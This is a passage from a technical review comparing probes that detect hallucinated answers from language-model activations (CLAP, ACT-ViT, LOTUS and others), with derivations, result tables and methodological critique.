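and the feed-forward block adds a nonlinear function of $r'$. (The formulas leave out normalisation and show one attention head, though an encoder can have several.)

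Training adjusts all the matrices and vectors together to minimise the binary cross-entropy,

$$-\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

with $y = 1$ for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the answer is wrong, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30.

The probe receives the vectors in layer order, but Suresh and colleagues do not describe a positional encoding. Without one, shuffling the vectors would not change the output at the summary token, and the probe could tell layers apart only by the contents of their vectors.

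### With fixed attention, CLAP is a sum of linear probes

Suppose that the attention weights are the same for every answer, and that there is one encoder layer without the feed-forward block or normalisation. Then the score before the logistic function is

$$z = w \cdot r' + b = C + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} a_\ell\, w^\top W_O W_V W_p\, x_\ell,$$

where $C$ collects the terms that don't depend on the activations. The four factors in front of $x_\ell$ multiply out to a single vector of 4,096 weights, $u = W_p^\top W_V^\top W_O^\top w$, so

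$$z = C + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} (a_\ell u) \cdot x_\ell.$$

This is a sum of one linear probe per layer, with weights $a_\ell u$. With a single head, all 32 probes point in the same direction and differ only in strength, so the sum equals one linear probe on a weighted average of the layers. With several heads, each layer's direction is a mixture of one vector per head, so the directions can differ between layers, but only in how they mix those few vectors.

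For example, if $u$ is (1, −1), three layers with activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3) score 1, 1 and −1. With attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 0.4, whereas a probe on the last layer alone would give −1. Changing the weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 makes the total −0.2, which reverses the classification even though the activations are the same.

The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so the output of layer 5 is still part of the activation after layer 20. In the weighted average, it therefore counts with the combined weight of layers 5 to 32, while the output of layer 32 counts only with the weight of layer 32. A last-layer probe counts every layer's output equally. Fixed attention with one head can give later layers' outputs less weight than earlier ones, but not more.

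The full version of CLAP is more flexible because its attention weights depend on the answer and its feed-forward block is nonlinear. For the same reasons, it has no fixed direction that researchers could add to the activations, remove from them, or compare across datasets, as they can with a mass-mean direction. The gradient of its score with respect to $x_\ell$ gives a direction for each layer, but that direction holds only near the particular answer. If CLAP detects wrong answers, the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but this information may not lie along a truth direction, and the model may not use it.

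Attention weights can be a misleading measure of which layers matter. Even in the fixed version, a layer contributes $a_\ell (u \cdot x_\ell)$, so a layer with half of the attention contributes nothing if its activation is at right angles to $u$. With two encoder layers, the first mixes information between positions, so a weight in the second no longer corresponds to a single layer of the language model.

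Suresh and colleagues left the role of each layer within CLAP to future work. Ciernik and colleagues (2026) inspected the attention of a similar probe for image models and found that intermediate layers helped most on tasks unlike the model's original training. For language models, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained separate probes at five depths, using activations from before the model wrote its answer. The best layer varied with the model and the task, but intermediate layers were consistently among the most informative. This finding supports the motivation for CLAP but doesn't show what CLAP's attention learns.

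### Five models, three tasks and a doubtful label

The models were LLaMA-7B, its fine-tuned versions Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, Gemma-2B, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose answers are short facts, and from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. One StrategyQA question is whether hamsters provide food for any animals. The models had no documents to consult.

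The first two tasks each had 5,000 training questions and 1,800 test questions, and StrategyQA had 1,832 and 458. For each question, every model generated one greedy answer, always choosing the most probable next token, and eight or ten sampled answers, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.

For StrategyQA, an answer counted as right if its final yes or no matched the reference. For the other two tasks, it needed a ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference, of at least 0.3. Refusals counted as wrong. Typical refusal phrases appeared in at most 1.4% of the greedy test answers on those two tasks, so refusals can't explain much of the result.

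The word-overlap rule is a bigger problem because it may suit some models better than others, although Suresh and colleagues cite earlier work in which it agreed with human labels 96% of the time. The usual overlap score, the F-measure, penalises extra words. If the rule uses it, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$ against a one-word reference, so "The capital of France is Paris" would score 0.29 and count as wrong.

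The error rates suggest that this happened often. On TriviaQA, the rule marked 43% of LLaMA-7B's greedy answers as wrong, 66% of Alpaca's and 85% of Vicuna's, although all three models share the same pretraining. On Natural Questions, it marked more than 95% of Llama-3.1's answers as wrong, against 77% for the much older LLaMA-7B. Suresh and colleagues excluded the Llama-3.1 results and attribute the high error rates on this dataset to differences between its questions and typical training text. Wordy answers from chat models seem at least as likely a cause. If so, a probe could earn part of its score by detecting long answers. A baseline that uses only answer length, like the one Rathmayr and colleagues trained, would have shown how much of the score length could explain.

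### Results on greedy answers

The two main baselines, a linear probe and a small neural network, read only the last layer. Suresh and colleagues also tested a linear probe on the most accurate attention head, and predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance. Each value is an average over the tasks and over three training runs. All probes were trained on greedily decoded answers.

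| Model | Entropy | Best head | Linear, last layer | Network, last layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.0 | 64.0 | 77.7 | 77.2 | **78.1** |
| Alpaca-7B | 78.6 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 85.8 | **86.6** |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.4 | 78.0 | 88.4 | 88.2 | **88.5** |
| Gemma-2B | 62.8 | **73.5** | 70.2 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | **69.7** | 66.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 |

CLAP beats the last-layer linear probe for every model, but by only 1.3 points on average. For Gemma a single attention head does better, and for Llama-3.1 so does entropy, which needs no access to activations. (SelfCheck, a method that compares an answer with other sampled answers, did far worse. Suresh and colleagues report averages of 54 to 60.)

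The results for individual tasks are more mixed. CLAP's largest gain over the linear probe was on StrategyQA with Alpaca, where it scored 84.2 against 80.1. On TriviaQA, the two tied at 82.0 for LLaMA-7B, and the linear probe scored higher for Vicuna, 94.0 to 93.3. On StrategyQA with Llama-3.1, every probe was close to chance and CLAP scored 50.0, while entropy reached 56.0.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. With 458 test questions, an AUROC of about 65 has a standard error of nearly 3 points from the choice of questions alone. The difference between two probes is less noisy because they are tested on the same questions. Even so, a 0.4-point lead for LLaMA-7B is weak evidence that one probe is better.

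Some other simple methods are also stronger baselines than a last-layer probe. Aiersilan's probes, for example, mostly did best near the middle of the model. In their 2024 study, Suresh and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer on LLaMA-7B and Alpaca for the same three tasks, with fewer training questions. Choosing the layer with the best validation score improved on the last layer by 1.2 points on average, and taking a majority vote of all layers improved on it by 0.7. CLAP's average lead over the last layer for these two models is 0.9 points. The training sets differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that choosing a layer well could help about as much as attending to all of them.

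In the same study, LLaMA-7B's probes predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA almost as well from the question alone as from the finished answer. Their average AUROC was 76.8 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and 77.9 at the end of the answer. They were therefore probably detecting mostly whether the model could answer the question, rather than an error in the answer. Alpaca's probes scored 59.9 before the answer and 84.6 after it, so they depend on information that appears only in the answer. That information could be a mistake or, given the labelling rule, the answer's length.

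### Results on sampled answers

A model whose greedy answer is wrong may still give a right answer when sampling. Suresh and colleagues wanted CLAP to tell these right and wrong answers apart, which they call fine-grained detection, so they added sampled answers to the training data. The next table shows the AUROC on sampled test answers for probes trained on both greedy and sampled answers.

| Model | Entropy | Best head | Linear, last layer | Network, last layer | CLAP |
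|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 84.3 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.0 | **89.9** |
| Alpaca-7B | 79.7 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 86.8 | **88.1** |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 | **93.3** | **93.3** |
| Gemma-2B | 72.4 | **76.8** | 73.4 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 74.1 | **74.9** |

CLAP's average lead over the linear probe grows slightly, to 1.6 points. This lead requires training on sampled answers. With LLaMA-7B, a version of CLAP trained only on greedy answers scored 74.3 on sampled ones, below the linear probe (75.8) and well below entropy (84.3). On StrategyQA, its score fell to 51.6, while the best attention head scored 71.5.

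How the training data was grouped mattered more than the choice of probe. Suresh and colleagues put all the answers to a question in the same training batch, the small group of examples used for each weight update. When they distributed the answers at random instead, CLAP's score on LLaMA-7B dropped from 89.9 to 81.3 and the linear probe's from 88.8 to 77.5. Alpaca and Vicuna showed similar drops, while Gemma and Llama-3.1 hardly changed. Seeing right and wrong answers to the same question together may help the probe learn what distinguishes them, but that doesn't explain why only some models benefit.

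However, these scores don't isolate fine-grained detection, because each AUROC covers the answers to many questions. If all ten answers to an easy question are right and all ten to a hard question are wrong, a probe that detects only the difficulty of the question gets a perfect AUROC, even though it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. Computing the AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers would remove this confound.

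### Transfer between kinds of question

For the transfer tests, Suresh and colleagues added three sets of questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The sets cover which countries cities are in, sports players' birth dates and film casts. With TriviaQA and Natural Questions, this makes five datasets and twenty ordered pairs of training and test data.

They compared CLAP with four ways of using separate logistic regressions for each layer: the last layer, the layer with the best validation score, the layer whose probe is most confident about the given answer, and a majority vote. They also included semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict how much a model's sampled answers to a question vary in meaning. The table shows CLAP's average gain as a percentage of each baseline's AUROC.

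| Baseline | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Most accurate layer | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | **−1.6** |
| Most confident layer | 4.9 | 1.1 | **−1.8** | 1.4 | **−2.2** |
| Majority vote | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 45.2 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 15.1 |

CLAP does better in most cells, but its lead over the best simple strategy is small. Averaged over the five models, it gains 3.9% over the last layer, 1.4% over the most accurate layer, and 0.7% over the most confident one. These gains are relative, so a 1.4% gain on an AUROC of 60 is less than one point. For Llama-3.1, the newest model, picking either the most accurate or the most confident layer transferred better than CLAP.

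The large gains over semantic entropy probes reflect the weakness of those probes more than the strength of CLAP. For example, if CLAP had an AUROC of 70 and the gain was 45%, the semantic entropy probe had an AUROC of 48, which is no better than guessing. The paper doesn't list the AUROCs behind these averages, so a higher average can hide pairs on which every method fails. This does happen among the few pairs with published scores.

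### Does the attention help?

To test what CLAP's encoder contributes, Suresh and colleagues ran an ablation that replaced it with two simpler ways to combine layers, using LLaMA-7B and greedy answers. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value of each of the 4,096 coordinates across the layers and feeds the result to a linear classifier. Concatenation projects each layer with a shared matrix, as CLAP does, then joins the projected vectors end to end and feeds them to a linear classifier.

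| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA → cities | Natural Questions → cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 77.4 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers per layer | 82.7 | 87.0 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 82.6 | 86.9 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Concatenation, no projection | 83.1 | 87.1 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 81.8 | 85.8 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
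| CLAP, two encoder layers | 82.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Concatenation is the most informative comparison because it is exactly a sum of one linear probe per layer. If $v_\ell$ is the part of the classifier's weights that reads layer $\ell$, its score is

$$z = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} (W_p^\top v_\ell) \cdot x_\ell.$$

Unlike CLAP with fixed attention, concatenation can use a different direction for each layer. It lacks the nonlinear step and answer-dependent attention that the full version of CLAP adds. On questions from the training dataset, every version of concatenation did better than both versions of CLAP. In this model, those additions don't seem to help, and a linear combination of layers is enough.

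The results hardly support Suresh and colleagues' claim that the benefit of attention appears in transfer, where they report significant gains over concatenation with comparable resources. From TriviaQA to cities, CLAP with two encoder layers had an AUROC of 57.4 and the comparable version of concatenation 56.8, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5 over three runs. Concatenation without a projection scored 57.5. From Natural Questions, CLAP led by 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.8. More importantly, an AUROC of 57 means that a probe trained on trivia mostly fails to identify which of LLaMA-7B's answers about cities are wrong, with or without attention.

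Transfer between the same two datasets worked much better in Gemma-2B, where CLAP scored 79.0 on cities after training on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, against 72.3 for the best token attention probe. The token attention probe was slightly better on TriviaQA itself, 77.7 to 76.3. (*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* combines the two approaches by applying attention to layers and tokens together.)

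Later work also found that simpler combinations can be enough. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reran CLAP on paired examples and got an average AUROC of 0.928, while a plain average of linear probes from several layers got 0.954.

The size of the projection made little difference. On LLaMA-7B's validation data for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, CLAP's AUROC varied by less than a point between 128 and 4,096 numbers per layer. On StrategyQA, however, it rose from 64.5 to 66.7 when CLAP had two encoder layers and no projection. For short factual questions, 128 numbers per layer keep nearly all the information that CLAP can use.

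### How large the probe is

Suresh and colleagues state that CLAP with two encoder layers has only 15,000 parameters for a model with 2 billion. This can't be right, because just projecting a Gemma-2B activation from 2,048 numbers to 128 takes $2{,}048 \times 128 = 262{,}144$ weights. In their own comparison with token attention probes, they report 930,000 parameters for CLAP on this model.

The other parameter counts contain smaller discrepancies. The version with one encoder layer for LLaMA-7B has 862,000 parameters in one table and 826,000 in another. The version that concatenates without a projection reportedly has 16.9 million parameters, although it should need only one weight for each of its 131,072 input numbers.

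CLAP takes little compute to run. With two encoder layers, it needs about 40 million arithmetic operations per answer, while LLaMA-7B needs roughly 14 billion to generate a single token. The number of parameters matters more for training, since a probe with a million parameters can easily overfit when trained on 5,000 labelled answers. A linear probe on one layer has about 4,000 parameters.

### Replacing answers that the probe flags

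A detector can also decide when a model should try again. As the second attempt, Suresh and colleagues mainly used DoLa, a method that changes how the model chooses each token. DoLa compares the token probabilities from the final layer with those from an earlier layer, and favours tokens that became more probable in between. The idea is that later layers add factual information. Applied to every question, however, DoLa also turns many right answers into wrong ones, so Suresh and colleagues used CLAP to apply it selectively:

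1. Generate a greedy answer and score it with CLAP.
2. If the score is below a threshold chosen on validation data, give this answer.
3. Otherwise, generate a second answer with DoLa and score that too.
4. Give the second answer if it passes, and decline to answer if it doesn't.

A simpler version always gives the second answer without checking it. Suresh and colleagues tested both versions on TriviaQA and StrategyQA with LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna. They report accuracy only on the questions a method answers, which makes methods that often decline to answer look better. The table converts their results into averages per 100 questions.

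| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Greedy answer, decline if flagged | 33 | 15 | 52 |
| DoLa for every question | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| DoLa if flagged, no second check | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| DoLa if flagged, decline if flagged again | 48 | 25 | 27 |

The full procedure gives six more right answers per 100 questions than plain greedy decoding, and less than half as many wrong ones. It gives about as many right answers as DoLa alone, with half the errors. Compared with declining to answer after the first flag, it adds 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so which is better depends on how harmful a mistake is.

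On TriviaQA with LLaMA-7B, DoLa lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 48.6%, a failure that the averages don't show. Using DoLa only for flagged answers, without a second check, gave 56.3%, still slightly worse than never using it. StrategyQA, by contrast, is unusually favourable to a second attempt because its questions are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer to the opposite always corrects it.

The procedure depends heavily on the quality of the second answer. When Suresh and colleagues replaced DoLa with random sampling, which was right only 27% of the time, the version without a second check reached 42.7% accuracy, barely above the 42.1% for greedy answers.

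Most of the benefit comes from having any detector rather than from attention across layers. Without a second check, CLAP gave 61.1% right answers for LLaMA-7B and 53.4% for Alpaca, compared with 60.2% and 51.6% for a linear probe on the last layer. With the second check, accuracy among the answered questions was 69.5% with CLAP and 67.8% with the linear probe for LLaMA-7B, and 66.7% and 66.6% for Alpaca.

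## Attention over layers and tokens together

CLAP reads every layer but only one token, the one that ends the answer. If a model gives a wrong name and then writes ten more words, the clearest sign of the error may be at the name's tokens. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate logistic regression for every layer at six positions, the first three and last three tokens of the answer, to find the best place to read. For questions about film roles, the best layer was near the middle in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and near the end in Qwen2.5-7B. The best token was near the end of the answer in Llama and Qwen, but near the beginning in Mistral. Using Mistral's best position in the other two models lowered AUROC by about 7 points (on a scale of 0 to 100).

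They therefore built ACT-ViT, a probe that takes in all layers and all answer tokens and learns where to look.

### The activation grid as an image

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The activations for an answer form a similar grid, with a row for each layer, a column for each token and several thousand numbers in each cell. ACT-ViT reads this grid with a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them:

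1. Shrink the grid to 8 rows and 100 columns by max-pooling. In a 32-layer model, each new row keeps the highest value of each coordinate from four layers.
2. Multiply each cell by a matrix that reduces it to, typically, 128 numbers. Each language model has its own matrix, called a linear adapter, which all cells share.
3. Cut the grid into patches, add learned vectors that mark positions, and turn each patch into one vector with a linear layer.
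4. Pass the patch vectors through a few transformer layers, in which every patch can draw on every other, and predict whether the answer is correct.

The pooling is there to shrink the full grid, which takes about 0.2 GB for one answer with 50 layers, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per cell. But max-pooling loses information, and a signal that consists of strongly negative values can disappear. If a coordinate has the values −5, −4, −6 and 0.1 in four neighbouring layers, max-pooling keeps only 0.1.

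The patch size determines what the attention covers. If each patch is a single cell, there are 800 patches, and attention covers both layers and tokens. A patch eight rows high and one column wide contains all the pooled layers for that column, so a fixed linear layer combines the layers and attention covers only the tokens. When training on a single dataset, Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried these two sizes and a third, and kept whichever did best on validation data. A good score for ACT-ViT is therefore not necessarily evidence that attention across layers helps.

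### Results and training across models

The three models answered questions from TriviaQA, the set about film roles, and two versions of HotpotQA, one with supporting passages and one without. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The models also classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset had 10,000 answers for training and validation, one per question. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the five datasets.

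| Probe | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, best layer and token | 79.8 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| Small network on the pooled grid | 76.2 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 79.2 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on one combination | 81.8 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 85.5 |

ACT-ViT outperforms the linear probe by 1.9 points on average when both are trained on the same data, and it scores higher in 11 of the 15 combinations. Its biggest gain is on HotpotQA with Qwen, from 80.6 to 88.0. The small network takes the same pooled grid as input but does worse than a linear probe at one good position, so more activations don't help unless the probe can use them well.

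Training on all 15 combinations adds another 1.1 points. Bar-Shalom and colleagues take this as a sign that different models share a signal for wrong answers. However, joint training also gives the probe four more datasets from the same model, and the researchers didn't train a probe on one model's five datasets alone. The extra data from the same model could explain the gain.

Their test on a new model is better evidence. They trained ACT-ViT on two models, froze everything after the adapter, and trained only a new adapter for a third model. The resulting probe averaged 84.7, about the same as a whole probe trained on the target data. But the adapter has roughly half a million weights and is trained on labelled answers from the new model, so it may account for much of that score. Training an adapter with a frozen transformer that has random weights would be a useful control.

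I would put less weight on the claim that ACT-ViT works on unseen datasets.

That test held out one model's answers to one dataset, but the training data still included the other two models' answers to the same dataset. ACT-ViT beat the best method based on token probabilities in 13 of 15 cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out linear probes because they thought linear probes could not be tested this way, but a linear probe trained on one dataset can score answers from another, as in the transfer tests of Suresh and colleagues.

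ACT-ViT takes little compute to train and run. Training on all 15 combinations took under three hours on one graphics card, and scoring takes about ten microseconds per answer once the activations are available. With a grid of only 4 rows and 20 columns, training took about a minute, and ACT-ViT still reached 86 on HotpotQA with Qwen.

### Five ways to read the same grid

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* compares five probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-7B across 32 layers and up to 96 answer tokens. The questions come from SQuAD v2, which pairs each one with a Wikipedia passage that may not contain the answer. The table gives results on 5,000 held-out answers.

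| Probe | How it combines the grid | AUROC × 100 | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Averages all layers and tokens | 74.4 | 0.53 | 0.15 ms |
| M1 | Averages tokens, scores each layer, adds the scores | 80.7 | 0.60 | 0.19 ms |
| M2 | Attends over all 3,072 cells at once | 84.9 | 0.65 | 5.62 ms |
| M3 | Attends over tokens in each layer, then over layers | 85.8 | 0.66 | 2.59 ms |
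| M4 | Attends over layers at each token, then over tokens | 82.9 | 0.62 | 1.34 ms |

The three probes with attention do best. M2 and M3 are effectively tied, and their order reverses in five-fold cross-validation, at 85.2 and 84.9. M4, which resembles CLAP applied at every token, trails both in each test. All five probes are fast compared with the 4.3 seconds the model takes to write an answer.

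M0's low score is partly due to overfitting. It scored 95.3 on its training data, the highest of the five, so a more constrained version might do better on new answers. The comparison shows that attention beats averaging, but it omits the simplest good alternative, a linear probe at one well-chosen layer and token, so it doesn't show whether attention beats that too.

The labels also limit the conclusions. Another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, labeled whether the passage supports each answer, and no person checked its labels. M3's AUROC of 85.8 therefore measures how well it predicts Mistral's labels. Systematic labeling mistakes, such as marking long answers as unsupported, can raise this score, while random ones lower it. The results are good evidence that LLaMA-2's activations help predict Mistral's labels, but much weaker evidence about whether the passage supports the answers. They don't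 address whether the answers are true.

Refusals are another complication, because a refusal counts as supported when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a probe can probably recognise refusals by their wording alone.

### How a probe gains by learning which questions are hard

In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) compared ACT-ViT with HARP, a probe that reads only the last layer, and with their own probe, LOTUS. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, on four question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer.

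LOTUS replaces attention with fixed summaries. For each coordinate in nine middle layers, it records the highest value over the answer's tokens, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. Each kind of summary forms a matrix $X$ with a row per layer, which LOTUS compresses from both sides:

$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F.$$

For the highest values in LLaMA, $X$ has 9 rows and 4,096 columns, and $G$ has 5 rows and 64 columns. The matrices $U_L$ and $U_F$ preserve as much of the variation in $X$ as possible, and computing them requires no labels. A random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) classifies the answer from the three compressed summaries, which contain 896 numbers in total.

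With ten answers per question, researchers can divide the data in two ways. A split by answer assigns each answer to training or testing at random. A split by question keeps all ten answers together. If three quarters of the answers go to training, the chance that a question ends up on both sides of a split by answer is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

A probe can then recognise a question from training and recall how often the model got it wrong. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, this makes a large difference:

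| Probe | Split by answer | Split by question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 86.9 | 78.9 | 8.0 |
| ACT-ViT | 87.9 | 84.9 | 3.0 |
| LOTUS | 92.5 | 86.1 | 6.4 |

The split also changes how the probes compare. HARP looks almost as good as ACT-ViT when the questions overlap, but is 6 points behind when they don't. LOTUS's lead over ACT-ViT shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.1.

Splitting by question stops a probe from memorising particular questions, but it can still learn general signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name. Learning these signs raises an AUROC computed over many questions, as it does for CLAP on sampled answers. If a model gets nine of ten answers right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard one, a probe that detects only which question is harder has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty answers.

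Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares wrong answers only with right answers to the same question. The probe in the example would score 0.50 on this measure. The table shows the ordinary AUROC followed by the within-question AUROC, both with questions kept separate.

| Model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 77.5 / 67.8 | 85.4 / 78.5 | 87.8 / 82.1 |
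| Qwen, TyDiQA | 79.9 / 82.7 | 82.8 / 81.9 | 87.9 / 88.1 |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 79.6 / 67.8 | 89.1 / 83.5 | 89.2 / 82.7 |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA | 75.0 / 75.9 | 79.4 / 80.5 | 82.5 / 81.3 |

On TruthfulQA, every probe's within-question score is 5 to 12 points lower than its ordinary score, so part of the ordinary score came from telling hard questions from easy ones. On TyDiQA the two scores are similar, perhaps because each question comes with a passage containing the answer, which makes the model's prior knowledge less important. All the within-question scores are well above 50, so these probes detect something about individual answers, but it could be a confound such as length, which also varies between answers to the same question.

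Neither LOTUS nor ACT-ViT clearly scores higher, because the within-question scores vary by 2 to 5 points between runs and the settings matter at least as much as the design. Sharma and colleagues ran ACT-ViT with 20 columns because their answers were short. With the default 100 columns, its within-question score for Qwen on TyDiQA rose from 81.9 to 85.3. Replacing LOTUS's random forest with logistic regression lowered its ordinary score for Qwen on TruthfulQA from 87.8 to 80.2. LOTUS has a clearer advantage in storage. It needs about 30 GB for the TriviaQA answers, while ACT-ViT needs more than 100 GB with 20 columns and more than 500 GB with 100.

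### What tokens add and what layers add

Probes that read the whole grid use more tokens and more layers at once, so their scores don't show which of the two helps. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* tests attention over tokens alone. Its token attention probe reads one layer and computes

$$z = b + \sum_j \alpha_j\,(w \cdot h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot h_i)},$$

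where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$. The same linear probe $w$ scores every token, and a second learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally, and the result is a linear probe on the average activation.

The study tested five models on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with probes that read either the prompt before the model had answered or the answer afterwards. The table shows AUROC averaged over all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

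| Probe | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of tokens | 60.7 | 69.5 |
| Token attention | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Token attention, soft targets | 72.0 | 75.7 |

Attention over tokens adds 8.6 points before the answer and 5.2 after it. Some of this gain may come from the choice of layer, because the linear probe reads the last layer and the study doesn't state which layer the attention probe reads here. On BoolQ, where the answer is yes or no, attention over the answer makes almost no difference, as expected with so few tokens to choose from.

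The soft targets replace the label of a single answer with the share of ten sampled answers that are wrong. They help more before the answer, where the probe has to predict a risk rather than judge a particular text. (For some models on HotpotQA, the scores with and without soft targets are identical to two decimals, which is unlikely for separately trained probes and may be a copying error.)

As with LLaMA-7B on TriviaQA, probes do nearly as well using the question alone, with the best score before the answer 3.7 points below the best score after it.

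Using several layers seems to help much less on this kind of task. When Sharma and colleagues gave the random forest 896 numbers from the best single layer, it averaged 86.7 over two models and two datasets, compared with 86.8 for LOTUS with nine layers. This agrees with CLAP's small lead over a well-chosen layer. For predicting wrong answers within one dataset, attending over tokens is probably more useful than attending over layers.

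Transfer between datasets gives a different picture. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, studied how activations change from layer to layer, using the difference

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}$$

at each token $t$. This is exactly what the next layer adds to the residual stream. They put the differences for all layers and tokens in one long sequence and classified it with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. The probe judges prewritten answer options, so the experiment uses paired examples rather than live generation.

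The table shows average accuracy on eight other datasets after training on one set of school science questions, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, all tokens, middle layer | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, last token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM, all tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |

Here, reading more layers helps more than reading more tokens. A probe that reads all layers at the last token scores 3 to 5 points higher than the linear probe, while one that reads all tokens at the middle layer does no better than the linear probe. This is probably because the best layer differs between datasets, so a probe that reads only one layer transfers poorly.

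The largest gain, on BoolQ, is doubtful because the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% there, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. This is strange, since ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and it may reflect a quirk in how the options were presented. Without BoolQ, the full LSTM's lead over the linear probe falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Damirchi and colleagues argue that differences between layers work better than the activations themselves because subtraction removes fixed information about the words. But adding up the differences through any layer gives that layer's activation minus the token's initial embedding, so an LSTM can recover most of what the subtraction was meant to remove. In their own comparison, the LSTM transferred better with raw activations than with differences after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6% against 79.3%), about equally well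 after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%).

They also tested whether order matters by processing each difference separately and averaging the results, which lowered transfer accuracy by 4 to 6 points. This baseline discards both the order and the layer each difference came from, so labelling each difference with its layer would be a fairer test of whether the sequence itself matters.

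## Mean shift and cross-layer attention compared on the same activations

In most of the experiments so far, attention across layers did little better than a well-chosen linear probe. Lee and colleagues measured how much of the signal an even simpler probe captures, then compared several ways of combining layers, including CLAP, on the same saved activations. They used paired examples, so the models read the answers instead of writing them.

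The models were the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The examples came from TruthfulQA (4,135 answers), HaluEval's dialogues (20,000 replies) and FaithDial (5,848 replies in conversations that draw on a source text). "Hallucination" means a false answer in TruthfulQA but a reply that the source text doesn't support in FaithDial. Every probe used activations from the last token. Unless the text names a model or dataset, the scores below are averages over the nine model-dataset combinations, from five-fold cross-validation.

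### From the mass-mean probe to penalised regression

Lee and colleagues subtract the average activation of the factual examples from the average of the hallucinated ones and call the difference the mean shift. It is the mass-mean direction with its sign reversed. A probe that scores examples along this direction alone did worst of four linear probes:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.834 |
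| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 |

(The paper lists some of the mass-mean scores under "Fisher", a name that usually refers to the covariance-corrected version, but they come from the raw direction.)

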